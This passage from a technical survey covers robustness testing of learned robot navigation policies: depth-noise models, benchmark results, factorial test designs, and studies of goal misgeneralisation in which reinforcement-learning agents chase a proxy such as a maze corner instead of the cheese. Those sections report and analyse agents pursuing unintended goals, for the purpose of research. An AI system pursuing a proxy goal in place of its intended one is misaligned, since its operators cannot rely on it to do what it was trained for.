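| Dropped readings | d̃ = 0 with probability p, otherwise d | p = 10% | 0 or 2.00 m | 1.80 m |
| Constant bias | d̃ = d + b | b = 0.1 m | 2.10 m | 2.10 m |

Additive noise has the same spread at every distance, while the spread of multiplicative noise grows with distance. At σ = 0.2, multiplicative noise has a standard deviation of 40 centimetres at 2 metres and 1 metre at 5 metres. A dropped reading looks like an obstacle touching the lens if the sensor returns zero, but like open floor if it returns its maximum range, as some sensors do.

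The average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so 25 readings reduce an error of 10 centimetres to 2. Averaging works for additive noise, and for multiplicative noise if ε changes with every reading. A constant bias remains in the average. Dropped readings pull the average towards zero, but the median is still 2 metres if fewer than half the readings drop out. Neither the average nor the median helps with a glass door that never returns a reading.

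The σ/√n rule also fails when part of each error carries over from the previous reading. Eurachem's *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty*, a leaflet on chemical measurement, gives instrument drift as an example. A moving robot also has to correct for its own movement before averaging, because the distance it is measuring changes. At 1 metre per second and ten readings per second, it travels 2.4 metres while collecting 25 readings.

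Simulators include these models as standard options. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.utils.noise.noise_cfg* provides Gaussian, uniform and constant noise, and can also draw a new bias at each reset and keep it until the next. AI Habitat's *habitat sim.sensors.noise models* describes a depth-camera model that lets the experimenter multiply the noise, for example by 5.

### What a fall under noise can mean

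A policy that relies on one precise cue should fail at a lower noise level than one that combines several. *LookasideVLN* (2026) tests a simulated aircraft that follows written directions past landmarks. The aircraft uses depth readings to locate the landmarks, but it can also infer their directions from what it sees. Gaussian depth noise with a standard deviation of 5 metres reduced its success rate from 14.7% to 13.2%, and a standard deviation of 20 metres reduced it to 11.1%. *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements* (2026) combines depth with greyscale images on a physical drone. The drone still navigated a corridor when up to 61% of its depth image was corrupted. An experimenter would need to repeat the test without the second cue to confirm that it made the difference.

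An early failure is harder to interpret. Many navigation systems have a perception stage that turns sensor readings into a map or compact summary, and a separate rule that uses it to choose movements. If noise puts a false wall on the map, a sound rule will steer around it and may never reach the goal.

The basic control is again a run with clean input and the same layout, start and goal. The experimenter then adds noise to one sensor at a time, much as *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) switches off one depth camera partway through an episode. If two parts of the system share a sensor, the experimenter should give noisy readings to one and clean readings to the other, then swap them.

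Another approach keeps the training method the same and replaces the perception stage. Jin and Shimada (2026) did this in *DeRep* for a simulated drone with a depth camera. They trained several encoders on depth images, froze them, and then used PPO to train a policy on top of each. One encoder learned to reconstruct the image, and a second, variational version did so with an added constraint on its internal code. A third learned to predict which nearby places the drone could reach and how far away they were, and a fourth learned both reconstruction and reachability.

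The noise test combined Gaussian noise, dropped pixels and coarse rounding of distances. At the highest level, 10% of pixels dropped out and the rest could take only eight values. A separate test used clean readings but introduced concave obstacles, such as L and U shapes, that the policies had never encountered. The table shows average success over three training runs.

| What the encoder learned | Familiar obstacles | Familiar obstacles, high noise | Concave obstacles |
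|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 67.3% | 35.0% | 31.2% |
| Variational reconstruction | 43.0% | 44.8% | 18.8% |
| Reachability | 68.7% | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| Reconstruction and reachability | 84.0% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Policies using the reconstruction and reachability encoders had almost the same success with clean input but differed by 24 points under high noise. The policies had the same design and training, so the difference came from the encoders. Noise did not reduce the success of the policy with the variational encoder, but that policy did poorly among concave obstacles, so tolerating noise does not guarantee that a policy can handle new shapes. Some of the smaller differences are uncertain because success varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 17 points.

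### NavTrust and the depth sensor

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing agents in scanned buildings. ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid follow written directions, while L3MVN, VLFM, WMNav and PSL search for a named object. The tests include eight faults in the colour images, such as blur, darkness, lens flare and lost frames, and four in the depth images. *NavTrust* also altered the written directions. An earlier benchmark, *RobustNav* (2021), combined camera faults with depth noise.

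The largest losses came from Gaussian noise on the depth sensor, with the colour images left clean. The table shows success with clean input, with this noise and with multipath errors. Multipath errors occur when light bounces off several surfaces before returning to the sensor, which makes the surfaces seem further away.

| Agent | Clean input | Gaussian depth noise | Multipath depth errors |
|---|---|---|---|
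| ETPNav | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | 47% |
| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| VLFM | 50% | 0% | 27% |

The ranking was very different when the colour camera was faulty. VLFM kept an average of 94% of its success rate in clean conditions, more than any other agent. Uni-NaVid and NaVid, which use only colour images, kept 64% and 62%. VLFM therefore depends far more on accurate depth than on clear colour images, although these results do not show which part of VLFM fails.

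A bad map is the likely cause of L3MVN's fall to a 2% success rate. *L3MVN* (Yu, Kasaei and Cao, 2023) describes an agent that builds an obstacle map from depth images and uses a language model to choose which unexplored area to visit. The agent then plans its path with the Fast Marching Method, a classical algorithm that computes distances across a grid. Because this movement rule is not learned, a learned shortcut in movement cannot explain the fall. In the paper's own tests, an agent that walked at random in the same collection of buildings never succeeded, so at 2% L3MVN did little better than random walking.

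Noise could ruin the map because a depth error moves a point along the camera's line of sight. If the camera is 1 metre above the floor and a reading of the floor is 20% too short, the point appears 20 centimetres above the floor, and the map may show an obstacle where the floor is clear. Each of L3MVN's images has 307,200 pixels, so even rare large errors can create many false obstacles.

Rounding the depth values had almost no effect on L3MVN and VLFM, which scored 51% and 49%. Neighbouring pixels on a flat wall mostly receive the same rounded value, so the wall may move a little but stays in one piece. Noise that is independent at each pixel scatters the wall's points in front of and behind the true surface.

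The cause of VLFM's fall to 0% is harder to identify. *VLFM* (Yokoyama, Ha and colleagues, 2023) also builds the obstacle map from depth, but it uses a learned policy to move between waypoints. That policy receives only the depth image and the waypoint's distance and direction, so noise on the depth sensor disturbs both the map and the policy. Feeding noisy images to only one of them at a time would separate the two effects, but Jiang and colleagues corrupted the depth images that both receive.

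Policies that rely heavily on depth do not always perform much worse under noise. ETPNav predicts its waypoints from depth alone, yet it lost only 3 points to Gaussian noise. It passes the depth image through a trained network, which may smooth out errors that a map would record as obstacles.

ETPNav was less robust on a second set of routes with slightly stronger corruption, where it kept 62% of its success across the four depth faults. When Jiang and colleagues added small trainable layers to its encoders and left the original network unchanged, it kept 89%. The original network could evidently still navigate once it received better depth features, so poor perception caused much of the earlier loss. The same method worked badly for camera faults, where the modified agent kept only 33% of its success.

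### Noise on one chosen pixel

*Embodied-Navigator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller drop in success. Its agent follows written directions by choosing a pixel in one of four camera views. The system uses the depth at that pixel to calculate a waypoint, and a conventional controller drives there. With multiplicative noise at σ = 0.2, success fell from 66.2% to 63.4%. This noise produces an average error of about 16%, or 32 centimetres for a waypoint 2 metres away.

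This test is milder than NavTrust's because the noise affects only the depth of the chosen pixel. The agent makes about nine decisions per trip, so the noise changes about nine depth values, while NavTrust's changes every pixel of every depth image. An error also moves the waypoint closer or further away without changing its direction, and the agent can correct its course at the next decision.

Feng and colleagues also move any waypoint that lands in a wall or obstacle to the nearest free position, to imitate the controller's collision avoidance. This correction uses data from the simulator about where the free space is, whereas a physical robot would have to find that space with the same faulty sensor. The result shows that the agent tolerates moderate errors in waypoint distance, but not that it could navigate with a noisy depth camera. Feng and colleagues expect larger losses from severe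 depth errors or a drifting position estimate.

### A perception fault that a filter removes

In *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters*, Tan and Lam (2026) test perception more directly. Their system uses fixed geometry to calculate an obstacle map from depth images. Small learned networks choose a nearby target from the colour image and plan a path to it across the map. Tan and Lam compare this system with NavDP, a much larger single network that learns the whole task.

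Their Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of kz², where z is the distance. This suits a stereo camera, which compares two images taken from slightly different positions. If f is the focal length, B the distance between the two lenses and s the shift of an object between the images, then

z = fB/s

A small error δ in the shift changes z by about (z²/fB)·δ, so the depth error grows with the square of the distance. At k = 0.05, the standard deviation is 20 centimetres at 2 metres and 1.25 metres at 5 metres.

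The table shows how much of its clean success each system kept over 101 episodes in simulated homes.

| Sensor fault | Tan and Lam's system | NavDP |
|---|---|---|
| Depth noise, 0.02z² | 100% | 95% |
| Depth noise, 0.05z² | 19% | 92% |
| Depth noise, 0.05z², with median filter | 100% | 92% |
| 10% of depth pixels dropped | 100% | 95% |
| 30% of depth pixels dropped | 91% | 61% |
| Darkened colour image | 100% | 95% |
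| Noisy colour image | 100% | 95% |

The median filter replaces each depth value with the median of a 3-by-3 block of pixels. It restored the performance of Tan and Lam's system from 19% to 100% without retraining, so the navigation rule was intact and the failure came from the map. The amount of noise removed is consistent with this recovery. On a flat surface, the median of nine independent Gaussian readings has about 41% of the spread of a single reading, so the filter reduces noise of 0.05z² to about 0.02z², a level at which the system had lost no performance.

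NavDP withstood the strong Gaussian noise but lost much more when 30% of pixels dropped out. Testing only one kind of noise would therefore have given a misleading ranking. NavDP's smaller losses of 5% to 8% amount to only about three to five episodes and could be due to chance.

Tan and Lam also ran 6,060 episodes with noise modelled on a real depth camera. The effect depended strongly on the environment. ViPlanner, another learned system, fell from 42.6% to 36.9% in homes but from 81.4% to 25.6% in one set of cluttered scenes. Tan and Lam's own system improved slightly in three of the four kinds of environment. They suggest this happened because noise made obstacles look larger on the map, although some of the improvement may be random variation.

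### New colours on the same layout

In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*, Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues (2026) changed an environment's appearance but not its geometry. Their simulated robot receives colour camera images, its velocity and the goal's relative position, but has no depth sensor. They trained every standard policy in a single photo studio, using a frozen image encoder. For the test, they replaced the floor and background colours with two uniform ones.

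The table shows the average success over five training runs for the new method and six of the 11 baselines.

| Image encoder | Original colours | New colours |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 87.2% | 52.0% |
| ResNet | 87.4% | 44.4% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 39.4% |
| MAE | 93.4% | 37.2% |
| CRL | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Autoencoder | 85.2% | 0.0% |

Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues report losses of 35% to 55% for the baselines. In percentage points, that range fits seven of the 11 baselines to within about a point. Of the other four, one lost 31 points and three fell to almost zero.

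These losses are clearer evidence of reliance on appearance than losses under noise, because noise destroys information and might make even an ideal policy do worse. The recoloured images are as sharp as the originals, and the same movements still lead to the goal. The new method's 82.6% also shows that the images contained enough information for the task. The baselines had learned to navigate in one studio with constant colours, so training never penalised them for relying on those colours, which fits the definition of a learned shortcut.

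The test does not show whether the dependence lies in the encoder or in the network that chooses movements. Two plain colours might also hide the edge between floor and background from some encoders. Training a second policy in the recoloured studio with the same encoder would test whether the encoder still provides the necessary information. If the second policy succeeded, then it does, and the first policy failed because of how it had learned to use that information.

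The new method trains its encoder on pairs of images that show the same position and layout in scenes with different appearances. The encoder learns to give both images similar codes. Training pushes the codes of other images apart, but less strongly when LiDAR measurements show that the surrounding geometry is similar. The robot does not need the LiDAR after this stage.

This encoder still depended on some aspects of appearance. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues tested it in seven new scenes, first with plain floors and then with textured ones, which had never appeared in training. Its success rate fell from 77.7% to 49.4%, and its lead over SimCLR shrank from 27 percentage points to 4. Lighting and reflections changed along with the floor, so the texture may not explain the whole drop. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) similarly replaces a checkerboard with photorealistic textures, and also tests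 robots with their LiDAR switched off.

Training the policy in a wider variety of scenes reduced the new method's average success in the unseen scenes from 63.6% to 54.3%. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues attribute the drop to the added scenes, which also all had plain floors and so made the policy rely more on constant floor colours.

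## An unseen environment combined with lost sensors

In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, Mahzarnia and Jamshidi tested five learned controllers in a simulated arena. They changed the arena's textures, switched off cameras or the LiDAR, and in one condition used new textures with the LiDAR off.

### A network wired like a fly's brain

The robot has 12 seconds to get within 80 centimetres of a random goal. The arena is 14 metres square and has 20 randomly placed obstacles. The robot has left and right cameras and a contact sensor, and it receives the direction of the goal. Its LiDAR has only 32 beams across 270 degrees, so neighbouring beams are about 75 centimetres apart at 5 metres. The network receives a beam's reading of r metres as 1 − r/8, which is 0 when the floor is open out to 8 metres and 1 at contact.

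Wang and Chen (2026), in *FLYNN*, introduced the design on which two of the controllers are based. It is a recurrent network that copies the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. The wiring comes from the FlyWire project. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes the project's map of about 130,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, reconstructed from electron microscope images of one female fly. The map determines which units of the network connect, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. At each step, the units' activity h changes by

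hₜ₊₁ = a·hₜ + (1 − a)·tanh(W·hₜ + xₜ + b)

Here x is the sensor input, W holds the connection strengths and b is a learned offset. The value a, which the network learns for each class of cell, sets how much of the old activity remains.

The five controllers are:

- FLYNN, which Mahzarnia and Jamshidi retrained themselves. It has no LiDAR.
- FLYNN-LiDAR, which feeds the LiDAR scan into 37 units that correspond to vibration-sensing bristle neurons on the fly's head.
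- EfficientNet and MobileNet, two standard image networks. Each condenses the camera images and passes the result, along with the scan and the other inputs, to a GRU.
- SmallWorld, which has about as many units as FLYNN but an artificial wiring pattern with mostly local connections and a few long ones. It also receives the scan.

All five policies learned to imitate a path-planning program. During training, each policy drove part of the time, and the program supplied the command it would have given in each situation. Only the two image networks also trained with missing camera or LiDAR input.

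### What the unseen environment changes

The unseen environment has photorealistic textures instead of a checkerboard, and Mahzarnia and Jamshidi describe the other conditions as matched. They do not mention mazes, dead ends, changes in connectivity or the distance between starting positions and walls. The LiDAR is noise-free throughout, and they report no change in camera noise. The test therefore covers a change in appearance and cannot show whether a controller would find its way through an unfamiliar layout. Wang and Chen report that the original FLYNN was also more robust to out-of-distribution data than conventional networks, but they do not specify in their abstract what that test changed.

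Each figure in the table comes from 500 episodes, with the same 500 random seeds for every controller. The 95% margins of error on the success rates are at most ±4.4 percentage points. Where there are two figures, the first is with the LiDAR on and the second with it off.

| Controller | Success, familiar textures | Success, familiar textures, both cameras off | Success, new textures | Collisions per episode, familiar textures | Collisions per episode, new textures |
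|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYNN-LiDAR | 96.6% / 83.8% | 64.6% / 45.2% | 58.4% / 44.2% | 2.3 / 19.3 | 11.4 / 36.4 |
| FLYNN (no LiDAR) | 95.2% | 53.4% | 29.2% | 2.0 | 49.4 |
| EfficientNet | 85.2% / 84.2% | 44.6% / 36.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 8.3 / 8.6 | 4.9 / 9.7 |
| MobileNet | 86.6% / 83.8% | 56.6% / 41.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 7.7 / 8.6 | 5.3 / 16.3 |
| SmallWorld | 88.8% / 71.4% | 53.0% / 36.2% | 7.4% / 26.8% | 5.0 / 35.6 | 4.7 / 44.9 |

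With all their sensors working, the controllers reached 85% to 97% of goals when the textures were familiar. When the textures were new, FLYNN-LiDAR reached 58.4% of goals, FLYNN 29.2%, SmallWorld 7.4%, and the two image networks none.

Every controller did better with no cameras than with cameras that showed new textures. Textures cannot affect a robot without cameras, so switching off MobileNet's cameras in the new arena should raise its success rate from zero to about 57%. MobileNet could therefore navigate to some extent on its other sensors, and a missing ability is unlikely to explain its failure with the new textures. Its reliance on the familiar textures fits the definition of a learned shortcut, although the fault could lie in the part that condenses the images or in the part that chooses movements.

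Training the image networks with missing sensors did not prevent this failure. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) notes that a policy can rely too heavily on one dominant sensor, and proposes selectively dropping that sensor during training. This teaches a network to cope with a missing image, but the network still treats an unfamiliar image as valid input.

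FLYNN-LiDAR performed well during temporary camera failures among familiar textures. When both cameras were off for half of every 4-second cycle, it reached 89.6% of goals, compared with 73.6% for the best of the other controllers in that test. It reached 65.2% when the cameras failed permanently at the start and 87.6% when they failed after 6 seconds. The 87.6% figure is partly due to many robots being at or near the goal by then, since the published energy estimates imply that an undisturbed episode lasted about 6.6 seconds on average.

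It is less clear that the fly's wiring is responsible. SmallWorld and FLYNN-LiDAR differ in their number of adjustable parameters and amount of training as well as their wiring, and Mahzarnia and Jamshidi trained each controller only once. Results for the same design can vary considerably. The original FLYNN scored about 42% in its out-of-distribution test, 13 percentage points more than the retrained version, although the training and test procedures differed. A stricter comparison would use many networks with the fly's connections randomly rewired. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) compares a controller for a simulated fly with rewired and random networks.

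### Why few collisions can be a bad sign

With the LiDAR on, EfficientNet had 4.9 collisions per episode among new textures, compared with 8.3 among familiar ones. FLYNN-LiDAR had 11.4 among new textures. Despite its lower collision count, EfficientNet never reached a goal in the new arena. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi warn that a stalled robot can avoid contact, so collisions have to be read together with success. Stalling probably explains EfficientNet's result, but they do not report the timeout rates or distances travelled that could confirm it.

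These counts also differ from the collision rates in Jestel and colleagues' work, where episodes end at the first crash. MobileNet averaged 219.9 collisions in episodes of at most 600 steps with its cameras and LiDAR off. That count probably includes repeated contact with the same obstacle.

The number of collisions also depends on how long an episode lasts. Judging by the energy estimates, EfficientNet's episodes without cameras but with the LiDAR on lasted about 237 steps on average. It failed in 55.4% of them, so the average would have been at least 332 steps if every failure had lasted until the step limit. Some failures must therefore have ended early, which left less time for collisions. Reporting the distance travelled and the final distance to the goal would help distinguish a careful robot from one that hardly moved.

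### When an extra sensor makes things worse

The LiDAR raised SmallWorld's success rate from 71.4% to 88.8% with familiar textures but lowered it from 26.8% to 7.4% with new ones. New textures do not change the distances a LiDAR measures, and the scan helped SmallWorld when the cameras were off, so the harm came from combining the scan with unfamiliar images. Collisions fell from 44.9 to 4.7 per episode when the LiDAR was on, which would fit a robot that had almost stopped moving.

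One possible cause is a learned shortcut. Every scan in training came with checkerboard images, so SmallWorld may have learned a rule that works only when the scan is paired with those images. Another possible cause is a mismatch in signal size. The network combines all its inputs in one shared state, and the scan and the new images together may have pushed that state outside its usual range, even if the network had learned to use the scan correctly.

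Other robots have learned to depend on sensors they did not need. In *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026) describe a robot whose head camera shows the way while its two wrist cameras show only the floor. Objects placed in front of the wrist cameras could make the robot stall, even though the head camera's view had not changed. The researchers suggest that the policy had come to associate the floor's usual appearance with being on the right path.

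Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, traced a similar failure to one input. They trained a robot arm to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high, using camera images and the arm's measured position. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height but in none of the 30 at 72 centimetres or the 30 at 90. When they shifted the position reading by the difference in table height, the arm succeeded in every trial at both new heights. A policy trained without the position reading succeeded in all 30 trials at 72 centimetres and 17 of 30 at 90. The original reading had been accurate, but the policy had relied on a relation between the arm's position and the table that held at only one height.

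Similar tests could help explain SmallWorld's result. Without retraining the network, an experimenter could match the new images to the old ones in brightness and contrast, or weaken the scan signal. If success recovered, a mismatch in signal size would be the likely cause. If it did not, the experimenter could train several copies of SmallWorld with the scan and several without it, all among the familiar textures. If the copies without the scan did clearly better in the new arena, that would suggest that training with the scan had taught a harmful dependence.

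### Separating the effects of combined changes

If a study reported only that FLYNN-LiDAR's success fell from 96.6% to 44.2% with new textures and no LiDAR, the drop could come from either change or from the combination. A combined test shows that a policy fails, but to find out why, the experimenter also has to test each change alone. The interaction between changes A and B measures how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

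interaction = S(both) − S(A only) − S(B only) + S(neither)

S is the success rate. The table applies this formula to three cases from Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's results.

| Controller | Change A | Change B | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLYNN-LiDAR | LiDAR off | New textures | 96.6% | 83.8% | 58.4% | 44.2% | −1.4 |
| SmallWorld | LiDAR off | New textures | 88.8% | 71.4% | 7.4% | 26.8% | +36.8 |
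| MobileNet | LiDAR off | Left camera off | 86.6% | 83.8% | 85.4% | 74.8% | −7.8 |

For FLYNN-LiDAR, the separate losses of 12.8 and 38.2 points, the larger from the textures, almost add up to the combined loss. MobileNet lost only 2.8 points without the LiDAR and 1.2 without the left camera, but 11.8 without both, so each sensor could apparently make up for the loss of the other. The combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses by 7.8 points, with a 95% margin of about ±6.6 points if the pairing of episodes is ignored. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although choosing a striking case from several tends to overstate the size of the effect.

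A wall-following agent is a more extreme example. Suppose it starts beside the outer wall of a perfect maze and its goal also touches that wall. Change A removes a piece of wall, detaching the section behind it. Change B moves the start so that the agent's right hand is on that section.

| Maze | Start beside the outer wall | Start beside the inner section |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maze | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
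| Section detached | Reaches the goal | Circles for ever |

Neither change alone causes failure, because the agent circles only if the wall it follows is detached. With both changes it always fails, so the interaction is 0 − 100 − 100 + 100 = −100 points. Testing only one change at a time would miss this failure.

*DoE for Troubleshooting and Improvement* gives this as the general weakness of changing one factor at a time. A factorial design avoids it by testing every combination. In the two-level version, defined in Purdue University's *Two-Level (2k) Factorial Designs*, each change is either absent or present, so k changes require 2ᵏ conditions.

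Suppose an experimenter wants to add loops, move the start, enlarge the obstacles and increase the sensor noise. Testing one change at a time takes 5 conditions, one for the original environment and one for each change. Testing every combination takes 2⁴ = 16. The 11 extra conditions are the 6 pairs, the 4 sets of three and the combination of all four.

With 500 episodes per condition, the full design needs 8,000 episodes, compared with 2,500 for the five-condition design. However, every episode in the full design helps measure every change, because each change is present in 8 conditions and absent from the other 8. If both designs had 8,000 episodes and success was near 50%, the margin on the effect of one change would be about ±2.2 points in the full design and ±3.5 in the five-condition design. The full design's estimate is an average over all settings of the other changes, so it can mislead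 when interactions are large. Running a carefully chosen half of the 16 conditions would save time but make some pairs of interactions impossible to tell apart.

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested robot arms under six changes separately and then all together. This takes 7 conditions instead of the 64 needed to test every combination, and each condition used the same 400 starts. At medium severity, the policy OpenVLA-OFT passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one from 13.5% of starts. From another 13.75%, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. Because these two shares were almost equal, the percentage of starts that passed all six separate tests was nearly the same as the combined success rate. Some of the unexpected successes may be luck, because passing six tests is harder than passing one. Sawada and Kasahara also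 point out that the design cannot identify which of the six changes caused a combined failure.

Testers also need to check separately that each task is still possible under combined conditions. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another set of tests for robot arms, five policies succeeded 70% to 88% of the time when the shape and position of an opening changed, and 87% to 99% when an object's colour or texture changed. With both changes, all five succeeded between 9% and 13% of the time. These rates are close to one in eight, and the test used eight tasks, so the combination may have made seven of them impossible. A colour change should not do that, so the two changes may have been combined incorrectly. Running a reference solution on each combined task would show whether the policies or the test was at fault.

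## Moving the goal away from its usual place

If the goal was in the same corner of every training maze, the policy may have learned to head for that corner rather than the goal. Such a policy can find its way through every new layout and still go to the wrong place when the goal is elsewhere. Changing the walls, obstacles, starting positions or sensors cannot reveal this while the goal stays in that corner, so the experimenter has to move the goal.

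### A wrong goal or a lost ability

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of failing in a new environment. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the intended goal. In a capability failure, it no longer does anything useful, for example because it gets stuck. Goal misgeneralisation may explain DT-Net's failure on loops. It requires training environments varied enough to teach general skills, and a second target that coincides with the goal in training but not in the test. It is a learned shortcut that affects the destination instead of the route. The training mazes contain the misleading regularity from the start, whereas in policy confounding the agent's own behaviour creates it.

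To measure this distinction, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some fixed square, or it is reacting by a simple rule to whatever is directly in front of it. For paths in a 20-by-20 grid, they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that the agent was pursuing a goal when it went efficiently to the goal's old position, and 7% when it mostly wandered at random. They generated these paths with hand-written rules, so the check supports the definition but does not show what trained networks do. The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments, where there are too many possible goals to list.

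### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues ran their main maze experiment in Procgen, a collection of simple video games with computer-generated levels. The network receives an image of the whole maze and has to move a mouse to a piece of cheese. They trained it with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. In the test, the cheese could be anywhere, but the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

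They then trained further networks with the cheese at a random position inside a square region in that corner, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16. Networks trained with wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but position still influenced the mouse until the region was quite large. With a wide region the cheese is rarely in the corner itself, but a mouse that goes towards the corner and looks for cheese once it is close would still succeed in all these training mazes.

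In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed networks from this experiment. The networks trained with regions of width 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the corner area. For the network trained with a 5-by-5 region, they collected 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside the region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

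The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner or to the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. Predictions based on three such distances were correct in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. Straight-line distance to the cheese seemed to matter even after accounting for the length of the route, although only the route's length affects how soon the mouse is rewarded. The network was therefore attracted to both the cheese and the corner rather than to a single wrong goal, and the maze influenced which one it went to.

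Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with regions up to width 10 and tried a remedy. They paused training after two-thirds of the steps and ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere. The language model GPT-4 Turbo compared pairs of these runs, and a reward based on its preferences replaced the original reward for the rest of training. Test results improved at seven widths, most at width 4, but not at width 1. The mouse finished training in the original mazes, where the cheese is always in the corner at width 1.

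Even when an agent clearly pursues the wrong goal, it can be hard to tell what that goal is. In the Procgen game CoinRun, the coin in training levels is always next to a wall at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to run to that end and often missed coins placed elsewhere. It could have been heading for the wall or just moving right. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall, so it was moving right. The mouse's goal is similarly ambiguous, since "go to the corner" and "keep going up and right" often produce the same path.

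### Inside the corner-seeking network

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network trained with the 5-by-5 region for the source of the mouse's behaviour. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers computed from the image. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese.

To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze and checked the mouse's most likely move where the routes separate. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself redirected the mouse more effectively, so other parts of the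 network must also carry information about the cheese's location.

These channels account for part of the cheese-seeking. Mini and colleagues did not trace the corner-seeking to a similar set of channels, but they found a pattern of activity that strengthens it by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get further into the corner. Adding this pattern made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to.

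The experiments are also evidence against a perception fault. When the replaced values placed the cheese far from the corner, the mouse tended to ignore it, just as it often ignores real cheese there. The network can therefore represent the cheese's position and still send the mouse to the corner.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues removed position as a clue by placing the training goal, a yellow diagonal line, at random. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 episodes (95% Wilson interval about 82% to 94%), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

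Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this preference with more than 1,000 agents and 10 million test episodes. They first found that shrinking the original images for the network made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They therefore redrew the objects in pure colours. They also used small mazes without dead ends, where one object never blocks the only way to the other.

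A digital image stores separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is red plus green. The table shows what appears in the red and green channels when the background is black.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

During training, an agent can find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer colour to shape. If the red line is replaced with a green one, the line looks to this agent exactly as it did in training, so the agent goes to the line and seems to prefer shape.

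The results largely fit this account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose it, while others still chose the gem. With a black background, agents choosing between a red and a green line split roughly evenly. An agent's choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the colour channel is not the whole explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

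Poor navigation does not explain these differences, since many agents with different preferences were equally quick to reach an object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured ability separately from preference, as the average number of steps to reach either object. This was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random.

Other experiments have found the opposite preference. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects with various colours and shapes. Some agents trained on one object, and others on two in sequence. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. In general, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young used larger images than Langosco and colleagues, which may have made shapes easier to recognise.

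Brown and Young also gave each object a score s for each agent, such that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

If A's score is higher by 1, the agent reaches A first about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' preferences were mostly consistent even for objects they had never seen. Agents also kept some attraction to features of their first goal after training on a second, so two agents with the same current task can behave differently in a test because of their earlier training.

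Testing one trained agent does not show how other agents trained by the same method will behave. If three agents trained to reach a white line all choose a white gem over a yellow line, up to 63% of agents from the same method could still choose the yellow line, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 26% with ten agents and 3% with 100. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found only one that navigated well and strongly preferred the white gem to the yellow line. If the true frequency of this behaviour is 1 in 512, an experimenter would need about 1,530 training runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

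### Training on layouts with high regret

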